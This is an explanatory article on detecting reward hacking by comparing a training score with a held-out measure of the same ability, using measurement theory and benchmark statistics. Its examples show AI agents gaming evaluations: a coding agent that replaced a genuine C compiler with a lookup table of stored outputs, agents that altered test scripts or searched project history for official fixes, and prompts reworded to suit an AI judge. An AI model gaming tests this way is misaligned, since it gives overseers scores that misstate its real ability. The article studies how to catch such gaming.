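# Detecting reward hacking by comparing two measures of the same capability

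## Reward hacking and the idea of checking one measure against another

Reward hacking is raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers now apply it to almost any AI system that is trained or selected to score higher. One way to detect it is to keep a second measure of the same ability out of training and check whether the two scores diverge.

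Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of reward hacking in *SpecBench*. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a compiler for the programming language C, i.e. a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. The agent could see a set of test programs and run them after each revision, and a search procedure favoured the versions that passed the most tests. Codex ran the test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The finished "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of a second set that the agent had never seen. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search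 chose the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

The training metric is the score that training, search or selection is used to raise, which in this story is the visible pass rate. A search over candidate programs raised it without retraining the model, but the effect was the same. The construct is the ability to build a working C compiler. Psychologists use this term for something that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from performance. The hidden pass rate is a sibling measure, which is a second measure of the same construct that plays no part in training or selection. The gap is the training metric minus the sibling measure, with both on comparable scales, so it was 97 points for the lookup table and 10 for the genuine compiler. A divergence is an increase in the gap over training, over time or relative to other models. An exploit is a particular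 way to raise the score without having the ability, such as the lookup table.

Much of the evidence on AI systems comes from benchmarks, standard tests that let developers compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The same benchmark can be a training metric for developers who train or choose their models on it and a sibling measure for developers who do not.

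This concern predates machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the processes it monitors. Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census but suspected the voting statistics, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs and power depended on the votes, while for decades so little depended on the census that nobody had much reason to corrupt it. A sibling measure is a deliberate attempt to create a measure that, like the census, there is little reason to corrupt.

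### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the system optimises. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In symbols, J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′) for some pair of policies π and π′, where J(π) is the expected total reward of π. If the hidden tests stand in for the true reward, the two compilers are such a pair, because switching to the table raised the visible score from 53% to 97% and lowered the hidden score from 43% to zero.

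Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The true reward is the value to the owner, one point for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change in the robot's behaviour can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be hacked, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

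The condition is extremely demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy meets each situation, so two different sets of weights will disagree about some small shift in behaviour. Non-trivial exceptions appear only when the range of policies is restricted. Nearly every real metric is therefore hackable in the sense that some change in behaviour could exploit it, whether or not training ever finds that change.

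In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider this too strict to be useful and define hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over that policy's behaviour. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the ordinary way. The correlation requirement excludes trivial cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This threshold suits systems whose performance collapses under optimisation. It arguably fits coding less well, since an agent that begins with an empty template and ends with a lookup table has made nothing worse but has still gained 97 points that it did not earn. For detection, it is more useful to apply the weaker condition that the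 score rose by more than the ability did.

### What a high score may hide

A score can run ahead of ability for at least four reasons, and only one of them is hacking on everybody's definition.

A program that looks up stored answers exploits the scorer, and so does one that alters its own tests. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of labelled examples, separates "evaluation gaming", which includes stored answers, from "reward tampering", in which a model overwrites the function that computes its reward, and from "environment exploitation", such as changing a time limit instead of repairing the code that exceeds it. Reward hacking is still common. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. The attempts included searching the project's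 history for the official fix. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

Memorised test items can produce the same inflated score without any exploit at run time or any intent to raise the score. A language model may have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Bean and colleagues consider this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, and they add that partial answers or closely related material can cause similar problems.

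Narrow training on the tested format is harder to identify. Developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so over the years their methods come to fit that particular task. Bean and colleagues liken this to repeated use of a validation set, the data on which developers compare versions of a model and to which they can gradually overfit. Even if every question is new to the model, the gain may shrink when the same knowledge is tested in another form.

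Finally, the ability may be real but narrow, in which case the score is accurate and the mistake is to assume that it applies beyond the questions tested. On a task to build a database, Zhao and colleagues found that agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each type of command. Each piece worked when tested alone, but queries that combined several commands failed because the pieces shared no record of the columns and tables involved. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Bean and colleagues give an example that involves no optimisation. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and success there does not predict success with larger numbers.

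Researchers usually call memorised test items contamination, and narrow training overfitting or teaching to the test. Their terms vary most for cases on the border between exploits and narrow ability. Zhao and colleagues call their whole difference between visible and hidden scores the "reward hacking gap", although they say that the database agents were not hacking deliberately. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) use "reward hacking" only for stored answers and doctored tests in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat. They call a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns zero for every large one a "heuristic solution", which they consider undesirable but possibly an honest best effort.

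Writers also disagree about timing. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model. They prefer "specification gaming" for unintended actions that score highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

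Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability, and that a faulty scoring path can mislead even without strategic behaviour by the system. They measure the damage as the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. This is close to the ideal quantity, but computing it requires someone to have already found the shortcut, and then to rerun the task without it or supply a credible honest baseline. Comparing the score with a sibling measure requires no prior knowledge of the exploit, but the result is less specific because any of the four sources of a misleading score can produce the same gap between the two measures.

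### The check and its two errors

The simplest form of the check uses one system and two scores. An evaluator chooses a sibling measure, keeps it out of training and selection, puts both scores on a common scale and subtracts. If the gap is larger than honest work would produce, the evaluator treats it as a warning and examines what the system did. The threshold usually has to be above zero, since even the genuine C compiler scored 10 points higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. A divergence, measured from an earlier stage of training or against comparable models, is therefore generally more informative than a single gap.

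Gabor and colleagues used a simple version of this check. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The check produced both false alarms and misses. It flagged some legitimate programs that failed a hidden test because they ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual input. In three other cases, an agent wrote a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general but passed every test, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. These three cases are misses only if heuristics count as hacks, but under either definition the false alarms remain, and so do other misses. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, once altered the test script but still passed every hidden test because the program it submitted was correct. Some programs with stored answers were not flagged because they failed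 even the visible tests. An accuracy figure for the check is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which behavior its users wanted to detect.

A check can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of hacks it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged programs that are actually hacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 programs are hacks, and that the check flags 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 honest programs. Its sensitivity is 80% (16 of 20), but its precision is only about 25% (16 of 65), even though it wrongly flagged just 5% of the honest programs. When hacks are rare, most of the programs flagged by a fairly good check will be honest. A stricter threshold usually improves precision but misses more hacks. Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a cheap first filter and then having a language model read the flagged code. Low precision is much less of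 a problem there than it would be if the check were used to publicly accuse someone of cheating.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to establish, because it depends on how many hacks went unflagged. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs by hand but could only spot-check the rest, so their count of hacks is a lower bound, and a sensitivity calculated from it will tend to be too high. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct, because their hidden tests cover only some of the ways people might use the software.

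The method assumes that the sibling measure tests the same ability as the training metric but does not share its exploits. To keep the ability the same, Zhao and colleagues limited the hidden tests to what the written specification requires. They also supplied a reference program for every task that passes both sets, which shows that a solution with no gap exists. To avoid shared exploits, they used new tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time, and the lookup table had no entries for these. If the hidden set had reused the visible programs, the table would have scored 97% on both and the gap would have been zero. A hidden set that measured something else, such as the speed of the compiled code, could have shown a wide gap even for a compiler that didn't exploit the tests.

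## What makes two scores diverge

The check works by subtraction, on the assumption that whatever the two measures share will cancel and leave the exploit. A simple model of a score shows what actually remains. Let T be a system's score on the training metric and S its score on the sibling measure, and treat each as a sum of four parts:

T = A + M_T + X_T + E_T

S = A + M_S + X_S + E_S

A is the part due to ability, for now the same in both scores. M is the method effect, which comes from how a test asks or marks. X is the points gained from exploits. E is noise, the chance variation that comes from which questions happened to be on the test and which answers the system happened to give. The model follows standard measurement theory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes several measures of one construct as sharing a signal while each has errors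 of its own, for instance from a confusingly worded question. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap:

T − S = (M_T − M_S) + (X_T − X_S) + (E_T − E_S)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out ability, but exploit points are only one of the three differences that remain. They made up most of the gap for the lookup-table compiler. A method effect can also be large. A system that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing on a test with four options per question and about zero on the same questions without options, so the gap is about 25 points with no exploit. An exploit that earns the same points on both measures does not change the gap.

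### Elements of performance and their weights

The weakest assumption in this model is that ability is a single quantity that both tests measure equally well. Education researchers had to abandon this assumption when American schools came under pressure to raise test scores. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a more detailed account, which *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) later described and extended.

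They treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for any aspect of performance that affects the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Solving a linear equation is an element, and so is skill at eliminating wrong options. If the score ζ is some function of performance on all the elements, ζ = f(π₁, …, πₙ), then the effective test weight of element i is the partial derivative

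λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

i.e. how much the score rises for a small improvement on that element when the others stay the same. The weight depends on the questions actually set, whatever the designers planned. In one test that Koretz and Béguin mention, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because algebra questions often used it incidentally.

Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. People usually cannot list all of these weights, but comparing them with the test weights sorts the elements into three sets. Tested elements matter to the conclusion and appear in the test. Implicit elements matter but do not appear in the test, and a broad subject has a great many of them. The remaining elements affect the score but have zero inference weight, such as skill with an irrelevant question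 format.

For small changes, the framework fits into the score model. If element i has weight λᵢ in the training metric and μᵢ in the sibling measure, and performance on it improves by Δπᵢ, real learning changes the gap by Σ(λᵢ − μᵢ)Δπᵢ. Suppose the training metric is 80% algebra and 20% geometry, while the sibling is half and half. A 20-point improvement in both subjects raises both scores by 20 points. A 20-point improvement in algebra alone raises the training metric by 16 points and the sibling by 10, so the gap grows by 6 points even though all of the improvement is real learning.

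When little depends on the scores, unequal weights do limited harm. People who are good at one part of a subject tend to be good at the others, so a modest sample of elements represents the rest, and the main problem with incomplete sampling is measurement error. Under pressure to raise the score, effort can shift to the elements with high test weights, and progress there then stops predicting progress elsewhere. Two tests that agreed closely before training may therefore diverge during it. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of the field's handbook, still builds on this work and holds that validity evidence from low-stakes testing is inadequate to support the use of tests for accountability.

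### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz and Béguin distinguish two kinds of test preparation, apart from cheating, that inflate scores. One is reallocation, which shifts teaching time and other resources towards material that counts heavily on the test and away from material that counts little. Students really do learn what they practise, and their results on that material can be accurate. The error comes from treating the total score as an estimate of how well they know the whole subject.

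Coaching concentrates on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion. A preparation book for a Massachusetts mathematics exam noted that questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally had whole-number answers, and advised students to try the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who follows this advice may answer the question correctly and still be unable to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 2 and 3. Coaching can also use genuine content. The same book singled out the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the exam often tested it. The rule is sound geometry but much too specific to represent the topic. Coaching biases the estimate for the individual element as well as the total, while reallocation can bias only the total. Koretz and Béguin admit that the line between the two is sometimes vague.

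Reallocation and coaching affect the gap between two scores differently. Reallocation widens the gap only if the second measure gives more weight to the neglected material. If the second measure had new questions on the same topics in the same proportions, it would show the same gain, and the gap would barely change. It could still expose coaching that relied on triangles having whole-number sides, provided that its own triangles didn't. A broader test written by people with the same habits might catch the reallocation but miss some of the coaching.

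In language models, training only on the kinds of programming task that appear in a benchmark is a form of reallocation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes something more like coaching. In a production system that used a language model as a judge, revising the prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. In the score model, points gained this way arguably belong with the exploits (X) because they don't reflect ability, whereas reallocated points belong with ability (A).

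### Gaps that arise without hacking

The simplest cause of divergence other than reward hacking is a difference of scale. Wahi notes that the gap depends on the score's units and zero point. If a proxy always equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every output correctly and optimising it does no harm, but the gap always equals that constant. Wahi therefore warns against comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

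Two percentages may not be comparable, because the same improvement in ability adds a different number of points at different places on the scale. Item response theory, a family of models that relate the chance of a right answer to a person's ability and a question's difficulty, can estimate this effect. In the simplest of these models, an improvement in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. A rise from 60% to 80% takes the odds from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 8/3. The table applies that factor to three siblings, each with questions of equal difficulty.

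| Sibling score before | Sibling score after the same improvement | Sibling gain | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points | 7 points |
| 58% | 79% | 21 points | −1 point |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 14 points |

Honest progress can thus produce a sizeable divergence when the sibling measure is very hard or very easy. The last row shows a ceiling effect, which is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best systems' scores had bunched together. Scores can bunch well below 100%. If the training metric saturates before the sibling does, further real progress raises only the sibling score, and the shrinking gap may hide an exploit rather than falsely suggest one.

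Selection creates a gap by chance alone. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training and often keep the one with the highest score. That checkpoint is probably good, but it has probably been lucky as well, and its luck will not carry over to a sibling measure with different questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for a proxy X̂ that equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If the noise averages zero, the expected true reward of a candidate that scored x̂ is approximately

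E[X] + (x̂ − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose that the checkpoints average 60%, and that real differences and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points. A checkpoint that scores 66% then has an expected true score of only 63%. A sibling measure of equal difficulty will give it 63% on average, leaving a 3-point gap even if the model has not hacked the first measure. Under noise of this kind, however, the true reward should still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. A sibling score that falls while the training metric rises therefore suggests another cause, unless the noise violates the assumptions.

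Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards, where the winner is the best of many models rather than the best of many checkpoints. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. This excess, rescaled to the full number of tasks, estimates the winner's luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. This is slightly more than the typical gain from a new record on this benchmark, which rose 13 times during 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the test private does not help, because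 the luck comes from which tasks were sampled and arises even if no one has seen them.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best and worst checkpoints of a training run typically differed by 3.5 points across 75 runs. But in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on roughly 300 validation problems beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points on fresh questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. To measure how much of a chosen checkpoint's advantage is luck, they split a test into random halves, choose a checkpoint on one half, and compute its advantage over the final checkpoint on both. They call the drop in advantage on the unused half "same-item optimism". An evaluator could run the same procedure on a training metric to estimate how much of a gap selection alone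 would produce.

The bias increases with the number of candidates, though perhaps more slowly than theory suggests. For K candidates with noise of standard deviation σ, a standard bound on the winner's excess is σ√(2 ln K). *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found a bias of 0.27 accuracy points in automated searches for machine learning models at the largest search budget, where the bound was 1.30. Part of the difference arises because the bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while the paper compared it with one already chosen using a separate validation set.

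### Why the change matters more than the size

Subtracting an early gap from a later one removes everything that stayed constant in between. With Δ for the change over training,

ΔT − ΔS = Δ(M_T − M_S) + Δ(X_T − X_S) + Δ(E_T − E_S)

Subtracting the gap before training from the gap after it removes the 25 points from guessing, if guessing is worth the same both times, and any other fixed offset. A 20-point gap that was already 20 points before training is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a gap that grew from 2 to 12 points needs an explanation. Wahi recommends this subtraction to separate miscalibration in the base system from what optimisation added, and also recommends reporting the two scores themselves. A gap can grow while the sibling score rises, stays flat or falls, and these are very different situations.

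The subtraction hides an exploit that the system was already using at the start. It also does not remove a method effect that changes during training. For example, a model can learn to put its final answer where the marking program looks for it, which can raise its mathematics score considerably without any change in mathematical skill.

When no early measurement on a common scale exists, Koretz and Béguin suggest comparing differences. An evaluator who does not know how large the gap between two tests should be can still check whether it is larger in schools that had unusually rapid gains or did more test preparation. For AI systems, the equivalent would be to compare the gap for models whose developers optimised for a benchmark with the gap for similar models whose developers did not. All the models take the same two tests, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels out, but a ceiling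 that only the stronger models reach would not.

Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, were sceptical of comparing trends on two tests. When the tests support different conclusions, even meaningful gains on one carry over only partly to the other, so they considered the simple comparison useful only when the disparity is very large. They had in mind pairs such as a high-stakes test and a separately designed national survey. If a second measure is written to the same specification as the training metric, a smaller disparity should be enough to suggest reward hacking, though probably not just any disparity.

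### A worked example

Suppose the training metric rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the sibling measure rises from 58% to 68%. The gap grows from 2 points to 12, so the excess gain is 10 points. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because the table above shows that a sibling measure starting at 58% would reach about 79% after an equal improvement.

Chance is a more serious possibility. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent right-or-wrong questions, i.e. the typical size of its chance deviation, as √(s(1 − s)/n). When scores are independent, the squares of their standard errors add up. The excess gain involves four scores, so with n fresh questions for each of them

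SE = √[(0.60×0.40 + 0.80×0.20 + 0.58×0.42 + 0.68×0.32)/n] = √(0.861/n)

With 500 questions, the standard error is about 4.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 2 to 18 points. The divergence is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 9.3 points and the interval runs from −8 to 28, which is compatible with no divergence. To distinguish an excess gain of 5 points from zero, an evaluator would need about 1,300 questions per test, far more than many agent benchmarks have.

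Using the same questions before and after training makes the comparison more precise. A hard question is hard on both occasions, so its difficulty largely cancels when the evaluator looks at changes question by question. Miller's formula for two scores on the same questions is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. Suppose that of 500 questions in the training metric, 111 go from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, while in the sibling 85 improve and 35 get worse. The gains are still 20 and 10 points, but r is now about 0.5 in each test and the standard error of the excess gain falls from 4.2 points to 2.9. The interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points. With 100 questions in the same proportions the standard error is 6.6, and the result remains inconclusive.

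Asking each question several times reduces noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points to reach conventional significance if the analysis ignores the fact that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with this question-by-question comparison and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints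 also prevents anyone from selecting a single checkpoint that scored well by chance.

These figures all assume independent questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Coding benchmarks may have the same problem, since a single flaw in a program can make it fail dozens of hidden tests, so 500 tests of ten programs provide much less information than 500 separate tasks. Matching the questions also doesn't remove selection bias. If the developers in the example chose the final checkpoint for its high training score, part of the 10 points is luck. Subtracting 3.86 points, the largest inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated, would leave an excess gain of about 6 points.

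### What a divergence can establish

If noise, selection and scale cannot explain the size of a divergence, the improvement did not fully carry over to another test of what was supposed to be the same ability, so nobody should report the 20-point rise as a 20-point gain in that ability. But the divergence does not show why. Ulurmak and Kurban make the same point about Goodhart effects in general, whose symptoms do not identify their mechanism. On Zhao and colleagues' coding tasks, weaker models tended to have larger gaps. The models' scores differed little on the visible tests, but the weaker models did substantially worse on the hidden tests, which require a sound overall design. Much of that gap seems to reflect limited skill rather than deliberate gaming of the tests.

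An evaluator can start to distinguish an exploit from narrow learning by breaking the scores down. Koretz and Hamilton recommend identifying which aspects of performance rose and by how much, then comparing those gains with the conclusions people draw from the total score. If a system does well on practised topics even in an unfamiliar form, and poorly only on neglected topics, it has probably learned something real but narrow. If its advantage on the practised topics disappears when the form changes, the cause could be coaching, memorised answers or an exploit.

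The next step is to examine what the system did. Shao and colleagues confirm a misleading score only when they can establish from the records that a shortcut was available, how the system engaged with it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. In their data, some agents opened a held-out file but did not use it in their submissions, so opening it had not inflated their scores. In another case, an empty submission received full marks, so the score was meaningless even though the agent had used no strategy to get it.

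Rerunning the task without the suspected shortcut gives more direct evidence. Shao and colleagues built an example from a benchmark in causal discovery, where a program must work out from data which variables influence others. The benchmark happened to list causes before their effects. A program that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639, with ordinary-looking code and no access to hidden files. Shuffling the variables removes this advantage but would not affect a program that could infer causes from the data.

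## What correlations among benchmarks can show

The check for reward hacking assumes that the training metric and the sibling measure test the same ability. Test developers usually support that assumption with a correlation. They give both tests to many people or models and calculate how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two mathematics benchmarks ranked the same models in unrelated orders, at least one would probably not be measuring mathematical ability. But Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the articles they reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

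A high correlation between two tests is not enough to show that they measure the same ability, because they can also agree for unrelated reasons, such as a shared question format.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, dealt with this problem by testing several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations in one table. The table below gives an invented example in which many models take tests of mathematics and reading comprehension, each in a multiple-choice version and a free-response version that a language model marks.

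| | Maths, choice | Maths, free | Reading, choice | Reading, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Maths, free | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Reading, choice | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, free | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a test's results are, for instance how well its two halves agree. According to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, they should be high, and they replace each test's correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

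The correlation of 0.60 between the two mathematics tests, which share an ability but not a format, is the evidence for convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires this correlation to be higher than those between tests of different abilities. It is well above the 0.30 between mathematics and reading tests in different formats, and it is also above the 0.50 between mathematics and reading tests in the same format, which is a stricter comparison. The difference between 0.50 and 0.30 shows a method effect, because the two cases differ only in whether the tests share a format.

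These figures come from a simple model in which ability accounts for 60% of the variance in each test's scores, format for 20% and noise for 20%, while mathematical and reading ability correlate at 0.5. Tests of different abilities in different formats correlate at 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a shared format adds 0.20. If ability and format each accounted for 40%, two mathematics tests in different formats would correlate at only 0.40, but a mathematics test and a reading test in the same format would correlate at 0.60. An evaluator who saw only the 0.60 correlation might conclude that both tests measure the same ability.

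### What hacking does to the matrix

Suppose scores on the multiple-choice mathematics test have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. One model in ten, regardless of ability, then learns to spot the right option from its wording and gains 15 points. The variance rises from 25 to 25 + 15² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 45.25, but the added variance is unrelated to anything the other tests measure. The test's correlations with the other tests therefore all shrink by the same factor, 5/√45.25, or about 0.74. The correlation with the other mathematics test falls from 0.60 to 0.45, and the correlations with the reading tests fall from 0.50 to 0.37 and from 0.30 to 0.22. The correlations among the other tests stay the same.

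A noisier test would also correlate less with the others, but its reliability would fall too. Here the exploit works equally well on both halves of the test, so reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.89. A test with high reliability and unusually low correlations consistently measures something the other tests don't. That could be an exploit or a real skill that only this test requires.

The drop in correlation is easy to miss when the models differ greatly in ability. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead of 5, the same exploit in the same share of models would lower a correlation of 0.60 only to 0.59.

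If every model gains the same number of points on a benchmark, its correlations with other benchmarks don't change. A correlation depends on how far each score lies from the average, and adding 15 points to every score also raises the average by 15. The ranking of the models stays the same too. A whole generation of models could therefore exploit a benchmark in this way and the correlation matrix would still look normal. The correlation between two tests can even rise if stronger models are better at finding the exploit, or if the same models exploit a scoring format that both tests share. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether the average gain on one test appears on the other.

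### Evidence from 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capabilities, including reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. Developers are often vague about what their benchmarks measure, so the researchers gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label.

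They could not fill in a complete matrix, since nobody had designed these benchmarks to test every concept by every method. Instead, they calculated the correlation between the model rankings on each pair of benchmarks, then compared the average for pairs with the same label to that for pairs with different labels. Before doing this, they dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored little better than the median one, and four on which the ranking depended on whether models followed an output format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those 52 questions.

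Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those for the same capability correlated fairly well, which is evidence of convergence. But they correlated no better than benchmarks for different capabilities. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities, the difference between the average correlation within capabilities and the average across them was zero to two decimal places. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly or not at all.

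The researchers repeated the comparison on individual questions, using item response theory. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. More elaborate versions add a parameter for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and a minimum probability for guessing. For each pair among 37 suitable benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the simple version twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them. Their measure was the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted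 chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If separate abilities predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

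Separating reasoning from knowledge improved the predictions less than separating the reasoning benchmarks from one another. For anyone looking for a sibling measure, a shared label such as "reasoning" is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks are especially close. The method can detect a real distinction, as the last row shows. Models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests.

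In a further test on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, or free response judged by a language model). Format had the larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

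The second result is less convincing than it looks because every benchmark in this set with a language model as judge tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. The comparison is therefore close to one between refusal and capability. This overlap affects the result with three formats less, since reasoning benchmarks come in both multiple-choice and free-response forms. A separate result on bias supports the same conclusion. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed much more closely than scores for gender, or for race, from two different benchmarks.

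The same approach can test a single benchmark's label. In BBQ, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning score. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. As a control, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and found that it clearly correlated more strongly with benchmarks that share its label.

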